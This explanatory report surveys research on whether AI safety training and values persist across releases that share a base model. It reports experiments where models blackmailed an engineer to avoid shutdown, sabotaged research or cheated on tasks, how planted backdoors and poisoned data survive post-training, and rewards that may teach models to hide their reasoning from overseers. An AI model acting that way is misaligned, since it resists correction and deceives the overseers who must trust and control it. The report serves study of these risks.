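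Much larger models show a similar pattern. Google DeepMind's interpretability team took the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, applied only the usual SFT stage, and compared the resulting models with the released versions, which had also been through RL and other training. The tests covered ethical dilemmas, refusals of harmful and of harmless requests, and cheating on a programming task. The team also ran automatic checks on answers to 50,000 anonymised user prompts. The SFT-only and released models behaved very similarly, which surprised the team. The team doesn't extend the finding to other companies' models and warns that future versions of Gemini may differ. The comparison also can't separate the effects of SFT from those of pretraining, because the SFT-only and released models went through both.

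If SFT sets most of a model's values, their stability from one release to the next depends heavily on how much the SFT data changes. A developer who starts each release from the base model but reuses the same SFT examples should get similar stances each time, even though no post-trained weights carry over. Fine-tuning each release from the previous one on new examples could change the stances a good deal, despite carrying over all the weights.

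### What one more round removes

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) gives the best estimate of how much safety training survives a later round. The study used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a model acts through simulated tools such as email, file systems and medical records. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky. In one, a user asks the model to increase a patient's dose of the diabetes drug metformin without giving the new dose. An unsafe model guesses a number and updates the record, while a safe one checks the record and asks the user. A second language model scores each attempt separately for safety and helpfulness, both from 0 to 3.

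Plaut had planned to take four open models that already behaved safely, train them to be more helpful and see how much safety they lost. But the models weren't safe to begin with, although their developers had given them safety training. Plaut therefore trained them on safety first, using DPO, and then on helpfulness. The measure of what survived is

persistence = (S_both − S_help) / (S_safe − S_help)

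where S_both is the safety score after safety training followed by helpfulness training, S_help is the score after helpfulness training only, and S_safe is the score after safety training only. As an invented example, scores of 2.2, 1.2 and 2.4 would give 1.0/1.2, or 0.83. A persistence of 1 means that the helpfulness round did no damage, and 0 means that it wiped out the whole gain.

Plaut ran every combination with two values of β, a setting in DPO that controls how far the model may move from its reference, and averaged over three random splits of the tasks:

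| Model | Persistence of safety, β = 0.05 | Persistence of safety, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Phi 4 (14B) | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.88 | 1.05 |
| Average | 0.84 | 0.84 |

On average, then, 84% of the safety gain survived. The second round used the safety-trained model as its reference, as a developer stacking releases might. This anchoring can't easily explain the result, because the first round was anchored to its own starting model in the same way and changed the scores far more. (A lower β should let the model move further. Bhatia and colleagues describe the opposite effect in their DPO runs, which conflicts with the usual reading of the formula.)

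When Plaut trained for helpfulness first and safety second, only 11% of the helpfulness gain survived at the lower β and 4% at the higher one. So a second round of DPO can undo most of what the first achieved. Plaut guesses that safety survived in the original order because safety and helpfulness overlap in these tasks, so a safe model may already be near a local optimum for helpfulness. The helpfulness training could also have been too weak to test this. It raised helpfulness only a little after the safety round, and a weak second round would leave safety intact whether or not the safety training was robust. Plaut doubts this explanation but hasn't ruled it out.

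The result also differs from earlier findings on chatbots, which had led Plaut to expect safety to collapse. Several groups found that a small number of hostile examples could remove a model's refusals, and that even harmless training data could weaken them. Those studies measured whether a model complied with harmful requests. In ToolEmu, the safe behaviour is mostly to check before acting, which a user might want anyway. The 84% therefore applies only to one kind of safety and one training method, and refusals could be much more fragile.

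It is tempting to extend the figure to a long series of releases. Suppose a developer stacks five such rounds after the safety training, and each keeps 84% of what the previous one left. The share of the original gain that remains is

0.84⁵ ≈ 0.42

so more than half would be gone, even though no single round looked alarming. But this assumes that every round removes the same proportion, and Plaut tested only one round. The first round might remove whatever was least secure and leave a core that later rounds hardly touch. Alternatively, damage might stay small until some threshold and then grow quickly. The answer is also very sensitive to the starting figure. With the lowest persistence in the table, 0.64, only 11% would remain after five rounds. With Llama's 0.93, 70% would.

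Developers also don't usually leave safety alone for five releases. If each new release lost 16% of the gain and then fresh safety training made up half of whatever was missing, the share s after each release would follow

sₙ₊₁ = 0.84sₙ + 0.5(1 − 0.84sₙ) = 0.42sₙ + 0.5

which settles at about 0.86. On these assumptions, the damage stops accumulating. The compounding example is more relevant to values that nobody retrains because nobody is measuring them.

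### Why RL may disturb values less than imitation

The type of later training seems to matter as well as the number of rounds. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four small post-trained models further on either mathematics or programming, using SFT on worked solutions in some runs and RLVR in others. They then measured 15 kinds of behaviour that the new training wasn't meant to change, including refusals, truthfulness, flattery, stereotyping and willingness to accept shutdown.

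SFT changed these scores by an average of 4.96 percentage points, and RLVR by 1.53. To separate real changes from noise, the researchers tested whether each change was reliably smaller than five points. SFT clearly shifted 18 of the 60 combinations of model and measure, and RLVR shifted 3. All three RLVR shifts occurred in Llama 3.1 8B, which got better at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round its refusals) and endorsed fewer stereotypes, but invented more facts.

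Under SFT, 28 of the 60 scores improved, 30 got worse and 2 stayed the same, with changes ranging from a loss of 26 points to a gain of 18. A single overall safety score could therefore have stayed almost level while many of its components moved. Stopping early would not have avoided this drift, because much of it had happened by the time the models learned the task. In one model's mathematics run, the instruction-following score had fallen 7.4 points by the first checkpoint the researchers tested and 11.8 points by the end.

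The usual way to limit such changes is to penalise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. If the original model gives each possible output y the probability p(y) and the new model gives it q(y), then

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) log(q(y)/p(y))

KL divergence is zero when the two models are identical and grows as the new model gives more probability to outputs that were unlikely under the original. Suppose the original model refuses a certain harmful request half the time, and the new one refuses it 90% of the time. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. It would be the same if refusals had instead dropped from 50% to 10%, because KL divergence measures the size of a change, not whether the change is an improvement.

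Elcock and colleagues added this penalty to SFT, so that training minimised

SFT loss + λ × KL(new model‖original model)

with three values of the weight λ. They did this for two of their models on both tasks and broke the scores down more finely, which gave 112 combinations of model, task and measure:

| Weight of the KL penalty (λ) | Average drift, percentage points | Combinations that clearly shifted, out of 112 |
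|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary SFT) | 4.68 | 32 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 | 33 |
| 0.10 | 3.80 | 27 |
| 0.50 | 2.29 | 13 |

The strongest penalty cut the average drift by about half. It also undid some of the improvements that ordinary SFT had made, as the formula would suggest. Training computes the penalty only on the training prompts, which here were about mathematics and code. A model can stay close to the original on those prompts and still drift on questions about shutdown or immigration, so a low KL divergence during training doesn't guarantee stable values.

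Even with the strongest penalty, SFT caused more drift than RLVR. One plausible reason is that RL is "on-policy", meaning the model learns from its own attempts, whereas in SFT it usually learns from text that someone else wrote. In Elcock and colleagues' version of RLVR, the model wrote 16 attempts at each problem and a program scored them. Training then made the attempts that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely. RL can only reinforce answers the model already gives sometimes, so it mostly shifts probability among them.

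A simple calculation shows how much difference this can make. Say the original model solves a problem with probability c. Among all the ways of changing the model so that it always succeeds, the one with the smallest KL divergence keeps its correct answers in their original proportions and drops the wrong ones. Each correct answer becomes 1/c times as likely, so the divergence is

KL = log(1/c)

If the original model succeeded a quarter of the time, the divergence comes to log 4, or about 1.4. If SFT instead trains the model to always reproduce one particular textbook solution, to which the original model gave a probability of one in a billion, the divergence is log(10⁹), or about 21. Both models get the answer right, but the second has moved much further from the original and is more likely to have disturbed something else.

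Real training doesn't fit this argument exactly. RL needn't find the smallest change that works, and SFT rarely trains a model to always recite one solution. SFT should also cause less disruption when the model could easily have written the training text than when the text is unlike its own. The argument gives a reason to expect less drift from RL than from SFT, but RL can still teach a bad habit if the reward favours it.

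The experiment isn't a clean test of the argument either. The RLVR runs used a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model's weights) half or a quarter of that in the SFT runs, and took fewer than half as many steps. They also included a small KL penalty. That penalty probably wasn't the main cause of the difference, since its coefficient was only 0.005 and a coefficient of 0.05 made little difference in SFT, although the two coefficients aren't strictly comparable. The smaller and fewer steps are harder to rule out as a cause. The researchers also ran each combination of model, method and task only once.

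Research on forgetting raises further doubts about whether RL is special. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) compared nearly 30 models with the checkpoints they came from, testing knowledge and reasoning but not values. It counted a question as forgotten if a model answered it correctly before training and wrongly afterwards.

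Some of these changes are just luck, because a model that guesses on a multiple-choice question may guess right the first time and wrong the second. With k options, accuracy a before training and accuracy b after it, the expected share of such cases is

(1 − a)/(k − 1) × (1 − b)

The share of answers expected to go from right to wrong by chance is the share of questions the model first got right by guessing, multiplied by the share it got wrong later. Suppose accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70% because 15% of the answers went from right to wrong and 5% went from wrong to right. Guessing accounts for about two percentage points in each direction. Subtracting these shows that the model forgot about 13% of the material and learned about 3%, which can't be worked out from the ten-point fall in accuracy alone.

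Harmon and colleagues found that forgetting was mostly low (under 10%) or moderate (10% to 20%). It was worse for questions about culture and general knowledge, and larger models tended to forget less. Models trained on narrow collections of code forgot the most, although some still gave the right answers, but inside computer code. SFT and RL for reasoning caused such similar amounts of forgetting that the researchers didn't separate them. Intellect-2, a model trained with RL, forgot almost nothing, but its stability is unremarkable because it also learned almost nothing.

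A model could lose facts and values at different rates, so these results don't contradict the ones on values. Harmon and colleagues also compared finished models whose training differed in many ways at once, which could easily hide an advantage for RL. Still, RLVR's smaller drift is best treated as a finding about four small models on two tasks until someone repeats it with matched learning rates and larger models.

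### When the score is stable but the value is not

A model can get the same score on a safety test after every round of training while the behaviour behind the score changes. In the simplest case, changes to individual answers cancel out. Suppose a model refuses 900 of 1,000 harmful requests both before and after an update, but now answers 50 it used to refuse and refuses 50 it used to answer. If the new answers are about biological weapons and the new refusals are about shoplifting, the model has become more dangerous. Counting changes question by question, as Harmon and colleagues did for knowledge, would reveal these changes.

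A score can also recover without the model returning to its earlier state. In some of Elcock and colleagues' SFT runs, flattery got worse early in training and then partly recovered, while the model's internal activity kept moving further from the original.

A third problem is that training can fix the behaviour in a test without fixing much else. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how this happened at Anthropic. Its main tests were fictional scenarios in which a model could serve its goals by doing something clearly wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. In one scenario, Claude Opus 4 had chosen blackmail in up to 96% of runs.

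To reduce this misbehaviour, the researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which the model resisted temptation in scenarios similar to the tests. Its average rate of misbehaviour across the three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this data it fell to about 1%. However, training on scenarios so close to the tests did not reduce misbehaviour on a broader set of held-out checks.

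A quite different dataset did better. In it, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, and the model replies thoughtfully, in line with the "constitution", Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. The examples never give the model a reason to misbehave, and it never uses tools. About 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well on the blackmail-style tests as 85 million tokens of near-copies of those tests, and the resulting model did better on the broader checks. The quality of the replies was crucial. The rate of misbehaviour was 19% when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit the constitution more closely.

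These results make it hard to interpret a run of perfect scores. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. But Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were the only released models that Anthropic trained on near-copies of the test, and later ones had the broader training instead. Sonnet 4.5 also scored almost perfectly, yet it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those in its training. The blackmail score therefore barely changed across these releases while the models' underlying behaviour improved, and it could just as easily stay the same while their behaviour got worse.

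Anthropic also tested whether the improved behavior would survive RL. It took four versions of a small Claude model, one with only generic fine-tuning and three also trained on documents about the constitution, and gave them all the same kind of RL. The versions that behaved better at the start stayed ahead throughout, both in avoiding misconduct and in actively doing admirable things. But the RL tasks were themselves meant to make the models less harmful, so the experiment shows that the effects of one kind of safety training can survive another, which is easier than surviving a long run of RL on programming.

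Claude's good behaviour also depends partly on which character the model takes itself to be playing. In one sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the model then falls back on what it learned in pretraining about AIs in fiction. They also found that models trained on the constitution answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, and Opus 4.5 still did so. Later training could conceivably weaken the link between the model and the Claude character, and tests that address the model as Claude might not detect the change.

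Changing the setting can have a similar effect. Anthropic did almost all of Claude 4's safety training on ordinary conversations, and the resulting good behaviour did not carry over reliably to tasks with tools. Plaut's four models had the same weakness. Their developers had trained them for safety, but they scored only 1.39 to 1.74 out of 3 on ToolEmu before Plaut trained them further. A developer could therefore preserve the original safety training perfectly through ten releases and still have an unsafe agent.

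To show that a value survives later training, a developer would need to train it into a model in one setting, put the model through a substantial round of unrelated training, and then test the model in settings unlike any in the safety data. Plaut's second round of training had a different goal, but the test tasks came from the same benchmark as the training tasks. Anthropic tested its models in unfamiliar situations, but its later RL trained them to be harmless.

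Lindsey (2026), an Anthropic researcher, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character frequently change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Nearly all the measures of drift described here rely on what a model writes or does during a test, so they will miss more as models write out less of their reasoning.

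## What the base passes to every descendant, and how a base ages

Releases that branch from one base start as identical copies, with the same vocabulary, factual knowledge and internal representations of concepts. They have also learned from the same text about how people and AI systems behave. Post-training changes less of this than the difference between a base model and a chatbot suggests. *Representational Inertia* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned model can remain compatible with the internal activity of the model it came from. When researchers inserted the earlier model's activity at a middle layer of the fine-tuned model, behaviour added by fine-tuning could disappear, even though the remaining fine-tuned layers still produced the answer.

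### Whether models slide back towards their base

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that post-trained models tend to revert to their pretrained behaviour, a property they call elasticity. They treat a language model as a compression program. If the model gives a token probability p, the program can store it in about −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. A model that predicts text better therefore compresses it better. But a network of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, and it compresses best overall by favouring the patterns in its largest dataset.

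Let D₁ be the pretraining text, D₂ the much smaller post-training data, and D₃ a still smaller set from some later round of fine-tuning. Let γ₁ and γ₂ measure how badly the model compresses D₁ and D₂. With l = |D₃|/|D₂| and k = |D₁|/|D₂|, the main theorem is

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl)

where Θ means "of the same order as". As D₃ grows, the model's fit to the post-training data worsens about k times as fast as its fit to the pretraining text. For Olmo 3 7B, k would be about 130.

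Ji and colleagues compare the two datasets to springs joined end to end. One force stretches both, and the softer spring stretches further:

F ∝ |Dᵢ| · ΔKL(model‖Dᵢ)

The size of the dataset corresponds to the stiffness of the spring, and the change in KL divergence to how far it stretches.

The theorem describes a model trained on all three datasets together, but developers train on them in sequence. During fine-tuning the model usually no longer sees the pretraining text, so nothing directly rewards it for compressing that text well. The proof also assumes that the patterns in each dataset follow a Pareto distribution, which Ji and colleagues name as the proof's main weakness. The formula is a good reason to look for reversion, but a factor of 130 shouldn't be taken literally.

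In one experiment, researchers split an SFT run on Llama models into thirds and saved a checkpoint after each. They then trained later checkpoints on the answers of earlier ones, and earlier checkpoints on the answers of later ones. Training later checkpoints on earlier answers gave the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, although the gap ranged from 0.0002 to 0.096. However, the two directions train on different answers, and those of earlier checkpoints may simply be easier to predict.

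In a second experiment, closer to what a developer would worry about, the researchers trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers started out safer but lost their safety faster, before the decline levelled off. The early decline was also faster in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining. If this trend continued up to commercial sizes, good behaviour would be hardest to secure in the most capable models. But training on unsafe answers should make a model less safe whether or not it tends to return to its pretrained behaviour, so the experiment can't show that these models were returning to theirs.

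Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, explain the same pattern differently. They split the change in a model's share of aligned answers (those that meet some standard, such as safety) into a driving force from the new training data and a rebound force from the model's own current habits. In the simplest version of their formula, the rebound force is

−π⁺ Σ aᵢ² + π⁻ Σ bᵢ²

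Here π⁺ is the probability that the model's answer will be aligned, and π⁻ is the probability that it won't. Token i comes next with probability aᵢ in answers that turn out aligned and bᵢ in the others. A sum of squares is 1 when one token is certain and 0.1 when ten are equally likely.

Suppose a model gives aligned answers 90% of the time, and its other answers begin with ten different words equally often. If all its aligned answers begin with the same word, the force is −0.9 + 0.01, or −0.89. If the aligned answers also begin with ten different words equally often, the force is −0.09 + 0.01, or −0.08. Training on varied safety data should therefore produce a much weaker rebound than training on a stock refusal.

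Experiments on models with up to 8 billion weights fit this prediction. Models trained on narrower safety data lost their safety faster, even when the next round of training used ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. Models trained to misbehave also rebounded, returning to normal after a few training steps on harmless data.

Pretraining doesn't appear in this formula. The rebound opposes whatever the model currently does most, so alignment could be fragile even if the base exerts no pull on the model. If so, developers who reuse a base could make safety training last longer by varying the examples. They could also screen later training data, since *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) finds that the examples that clash most with a model's current predictions cause the most reversion. Reversion isn't inevitable, since most of the safety gain in Plaut's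 experiments survived a round of helpfulness training.

Huang and colleagues also trained models towards a behaviour, reversed it until the score was back near its starting level, and then trained towards the same behaviour again. The longer the first round had been, the faster the models relearned the behaviour, even though their scores before relearning were about the same. Elasticity alone doesn't explain this result, which also held for harmful behaviour. In a stacked series of releases, a harmful behaviour that the developer had trained away, and that no test could still detect, might therefore return quickly. Going back to the base would remove this lingering effect along with the rest of the old post-training.

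### What a base learns from text about AI

Pretraining text includes a lot of writing about AI, from research papers to stories in which machines deceive people or seize power. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text makes models behave worse in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights, each on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of mid-training, and varied only the material about AI. For one version they filtered out most discussion of AI, replacing about 9% of the pretraining data. For two others they kept everything and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, about AIs facing high-stakes decisions. The AIs in these documents behaved well in one version and badly in the other.

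The test had 4,174 questions. Each described a situation and offered two actions, one of which was misaligned but useful for almost any goal, such as avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, and the researchers held out the other 1,503. Before post-training, the models chose the misaligned action this often:

| Pretraining text about AI | Situations the documents covered | Held-out situations |
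|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Adding examples of good behaviour worked far better than removing discussion of AI, and the improvement extended to situations that the documents hadn't covered.

The researchers then gave all four models the same SFT and DPO. When a system prompt also instructed them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unchanged model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the model with added good behaviour chose it 9% of the time. The gap between them was 36 percentage points before post-training and 25 after, so about 70% of it remained. This figure is rough because the prompts before and after were different.

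Better-targeted post-training might have closed more of the gap. The safety examples mostly concerned misuse, such as requests for toxic or dangerous content, while the test was about deception and power-seeking. The post-training also included no RL. A preference between two written options may not predict what an agent would do with real tools.

A worse base may not always lead to worse releases. Tice and colleagues found that, after post-training, a model whose base training included extra text showing bad behaviour was more aligned than the unchanged model. They suggest that a network that has learned to represent a bad behaviour clearly may be easier to train out of it. But when they added the same kind of text only near the end of base training, misalignment stayed higher after post-training.

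Developers who want to keep an old base need to know whether good examples still work when added late. In Tice and colleagues' experiments, the post-trained model chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time when the good examples appeared throughout pretraining, and 15.2% when they appeared only in an extra billion tokens at the end. On this evidence, a developer could fix most of the problem in an existing base with little extra training.

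In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) found a much larger advantage in starting early. They pretrained models with 3 billion weights on 500 billion tokens, and inserted short comments into about a tenth of the documents. Each comment was a first-person reflection on the text, written in the voice of the future assistant and following a written constitution. One model saw the comments throughout pretraining and another saw them only in mid-training. After identical SFT, the first model chose the risky option in moral dilemmas 19 percentage points less often than the second, which did no better than a model that had never seen the comments. With a smaller model and a fifth as much text, the difference was only about 4 points.

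The early advantage also outlasted some unrelated training. After training on 60,000 chemistry examples, all the models followed the constitution less well and took more risks, but those with early comments still did best. The early comments did not protect refusals in the same way, and the share of plainly harmful requests that succeeded rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. That share stayed at about 2% when the researchers mixed 3,000 of the original safety examples into the chemistry training.

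The two groups' results may differ because many of Tice and colleagues' questions closely matched the added documents, while Minder and colleagues had written no documents aimed at their test dilemmas. Perhaps text added late in training is enough to teach a model what to do in the situations the text describes, but not to change the model's general priorities. In that case, mid-training could patch particular behaviours in an old base, but deeper changes would need a new pretraining run. Minder and colleagues didn't test RL either, so it isn't clear whether either kind of change would survive the long RL runs that commercial models now receive.

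### Hidden faults in a shared base

A backdoor is a fault that stays hidden in ordinary use because it appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) summarises early work in which faults planted in pretraining data could survive later SFT and DPO. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that a planted fault could also outlast a clean sequence of SFT, DPO and RL in models with up to 4 billion weights. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, report that when a company builds on another developer's model, faults already present in that model can stay active after the company's own harmless SFT and RL.

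Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can strengthen a fault rather than dilute it. They told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but a model can pick up a trait from number sequences written by a copy of itself. When the researchers fine-tuned the original model on these lists alone, it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, it answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never if it didn't.

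Training for longer wasn't the reason. The same number of training steps on the 5,000 lists alone still produced no German. The researchers explain the effect with a simple regression model. In the first set of lists, the number task and the name Michael always appear together, so the model can't tell which of them goes with German, and it mostly attributes the German to the task. The clean lists show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the only explanation. The predicted strength of the trait is

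L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c))

where nₚ is the number of poisoned examples, n_c the number of clean ones, and q how similar the two kinds are, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the name. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. With 100,000 clean examples of the same kind, L rises to 0.76.

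Clarke and colleagues saw the same effect with a harmful trait. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of an assistant cheating on tasks, under a system prompt that asked only for a passing grade. Under that prompt, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, up from 4.3% before training. When 80% of the training examples were clean, the rate under that prompt rose to 15.7%, but the rate under an ordinary prompt stayed at 4.5%.

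This is a problem for developers who reuse post-training data. A flawed batch could pass a test on its own, do no harm in one release, and then produce a hidden behavior in the next because the developer had added good data of the same kind. Clarke and colleagues showed this only in small models, and only when the flawed and good data were in the same fine-tuning run. They didn't test pretraining, so it is still a conjecture that clean post-training data could bring out a dormant fault in a base model.

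If a base has a fault that survives post-training, the fault could affect every release built on that base. Suppose each new base has a 2% chance of such a fault. A developer who makes ten releases from ten separate bases has an 18% chance of at least one faulty release, and in that case probably only one would be faulty. If all ten releases share a base, the chance of any fault is only 2%, but a fault would affect all ten. The average number of faulty releases is 0.2 in both cases, but sharing a base makes faults rarer and makes each one affect more releases.

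Reusing a base also makes some usual safeguards less useful. Comparing a release with its predecessor won't reveal a fault that both have, and going back to the previous version won't remove it. Starting each round of post-training from the original base can also restore a fault that the previous round happened to remove. On the other hand, developers have more time to examine a base they keep for years, and once they find a fault, they know which releases to check. Researchers planted all the faults in these experiments, and a compromised base behind a whole line of commercial releases remains a conjecture.

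### Old knowledge and the wrong year

A base model doesn't deteriorate in storage. It ages because the world changes, and because developers train it further to keep up.

The simplest sign of age is that the facts are out of date. A model whose training text ends in 2024 may recommend software that was found to have a serious security hole in 2025, or miss a new warning about a drug. Web search helps, but only if the model detects that it needs to search. These gaps in knowledge are easy to measure, but serious harm from them is still only a plausible conjecture.

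Confusion about the present date is a separate problem that training on newer facts may not fix. A model trained on text about events in 2025 may still answer as if it were 2024, because most of its training text is older. Users have described Gemini 3 Pro denying that it could be 2026 and treating events from that year as fiction. A model that mistakes a real emergency for fiction might act less carefully. A model might also treat a recent date as a sign of a test, and behave better than it otherwise would. Both dangers are conjectures, but a developer could check for them by running the same safety test with different dates in the prompt.

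A partial refresh through mid-training can leave a model with uneven knowledge, as may have happened with GPT-5.2. A bigger safety concern is that a refresh may change more than knowledge. Tice and colleagues showed this in a small model, where synthetic text about misbehaving AIs had a lasting effect if it came late. Recent web pages probably contain more about AI misbehaviour than older ones, so a routine update might have a similar effect, but nobody has shown this for a commercial model. A refresh could also affect how well later safety training lasts. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) tests whether the final stretch of pretraining changes how much ordinary DPO or RL erodes refusals.

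### Whether an old base becomes harder to train

The more worrying kind of ageing would be a loss of the ability to learn. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an early Olmo model with about a billion weights. The base kept improving as it trained on more text. But after the same instruction training, the checkpoint from 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on instruction-following and about 2% lower on science questions than the one from 2.3 trillion.

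The researchers' explanation is that long pretraining makes a network more sensitive to any change in its weights. In very small models, they added random noise of a fixed size to the weights and found that the damage grew steadily with the amount of pretraining. They also worked out why this happens in a simple linear network, which learns features one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ², but gives the noise one more thing to damage. If the noise has variance v and the network has width d, the overall change in loss is about

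(2dv − σ)σ

With 2dv = 0.2, learning a feature of strength 0.5 lowers the loss by 0.15, while learning one of strength 0.1 raises it by 0.01. Once only features this weak remain to be learned, more pretraining makes the disturbed network worse. Smaller adjustments during fine-tuning can delay the damage, but the model may then learn less of what the developer wants to teach it.

OLMo-1B began to decline at about 2.5 trillion training tokens, or 2,500 per weight. A 7-billion-weight Olmo model showed no such decline at up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 per weight. The base of DeepSeek-V3.2 was trained on about 16.6 trillion tokens and has 671 billion weights, which works out to 25 tokens per weight. If the point where decline begins depended on this ratio, DeepSeek's base would be far below it, even counting only the weights the network uses for each token.

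But the ratio may be too reassuring. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, studied plasticity loss, a decline in how well a network learns new material from a fixed amount of training. They trained models with 5 million to 314 million weights on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After every cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese and measured the area under its loss curve (AUC), which is smaller when the model learns faster. Their measure of the change after k cycles was

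100 × (AUCₖ/AUC₁ − 1)

The two smallest models got worse at learning Vietnamese immediately after the first cycle. A model with 83 million weights began to decline only after the seventh, and the largest improved by more than 1.5% before it declined. All the models eventually declined. The decline began later in larger models, but the delay grew less than in proportion to their size, so larger models should begin to decline at fewer tokens per weight. Models trained on a constant mixture of languages also lost plasticity, so the problem can arise without abrupt changes in the training data.

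The largest of these models is about 2,000 times smaller than DeepSeek-V3, so extending the trend that far would be guesswork. Neither this problem nor the one in OLMo-1B has been demonstrated at frontier scale. Starting again isn't an easy remedy. In experiments on continued pretraining, *FIRE* (2026) found that resetting all of a model's weights before training on the new text gave worse results than continuing to train a network that had already lost plasticity.

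Both lines of research measured general ability, not safety. Ji and colleagues came closest to demonstrating a safety effect. They found that safety training became easier to undo in TinyLlama, a model about the size of OLMo-1B, as its pretraining went from 2 trillion to 3 trillion tokens. The growing sensitivity that Springer and colleagues found could explain this without any pull towards the base, but nobody has tested the connection directly. The idea that an old commercial base would absorb new safety training less well is also only a conjecture.

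Commercial practice suggests that any loss of plasticity so far has been manageable. DeepSeek trained its V3 base on 12% more text and still got a competitive model, and OpenAI probably built GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 on one refreshed base. The risk depends on how much training the weights have had, not how many releases came from them. Ten releases branched from one unchanged base all start from the same weights, so no plasticity is lost between them. A loss would be most likely to appear after repeated refreshes or stacked RL runs, which add training to the same weights.

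## Reward errors that reached several releases

A developer can use a faulty reward in RL for a long time without noticing, and can reuse data shaped by it for even longer. OpenAI and Anthropic have both documented cases. A reward for playful writing gave ChatGPT a habit of mentioning goblins. Both companies also accidentally let the reward depend on the reasoning that models write before they answer, which may have taught the models to write down less of what an overseer needs to see.

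### A reward for playfulness

In November 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. The company started checking it for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find the increases especially alarming at the time.

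Mentions rose further with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and this time there was a clue to the cause. ChatGPT let users choose a personality for the model, and one of them, "Nerdy", came with standing instructions to use playful language and enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Mentions per response were therefore

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

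times as common under Nerdy as elsewhere. If the model had simply picked up an internet fashion, the goblins should have been spread more evenly.

The instructions explained part of this, but the habit had grown from release to release, so OpenAI suspected the training too. It used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers from RL that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other answers to the same tasks. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers containing these words. A reward unrelated to the words would do so in about half. The figure doesn't show how much higher the scores were. It also doesn't show whether the creatures themselves or the playful writing around them raised the scores, though RL would reinforce the words in either case.

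Even a weak preference can have a large effect, because RL applies it again and again. In a simplified model, each update multiplies the odds of an output by

e^(ηΔ)

where Δ is the difference in score and η is how strongly the update responds to it. If ηΔ is 0.1, thirty updates multiply the odds by e³, or about 20. A word that used to appear in one answer in 1,000 would then appear in about one in 50.

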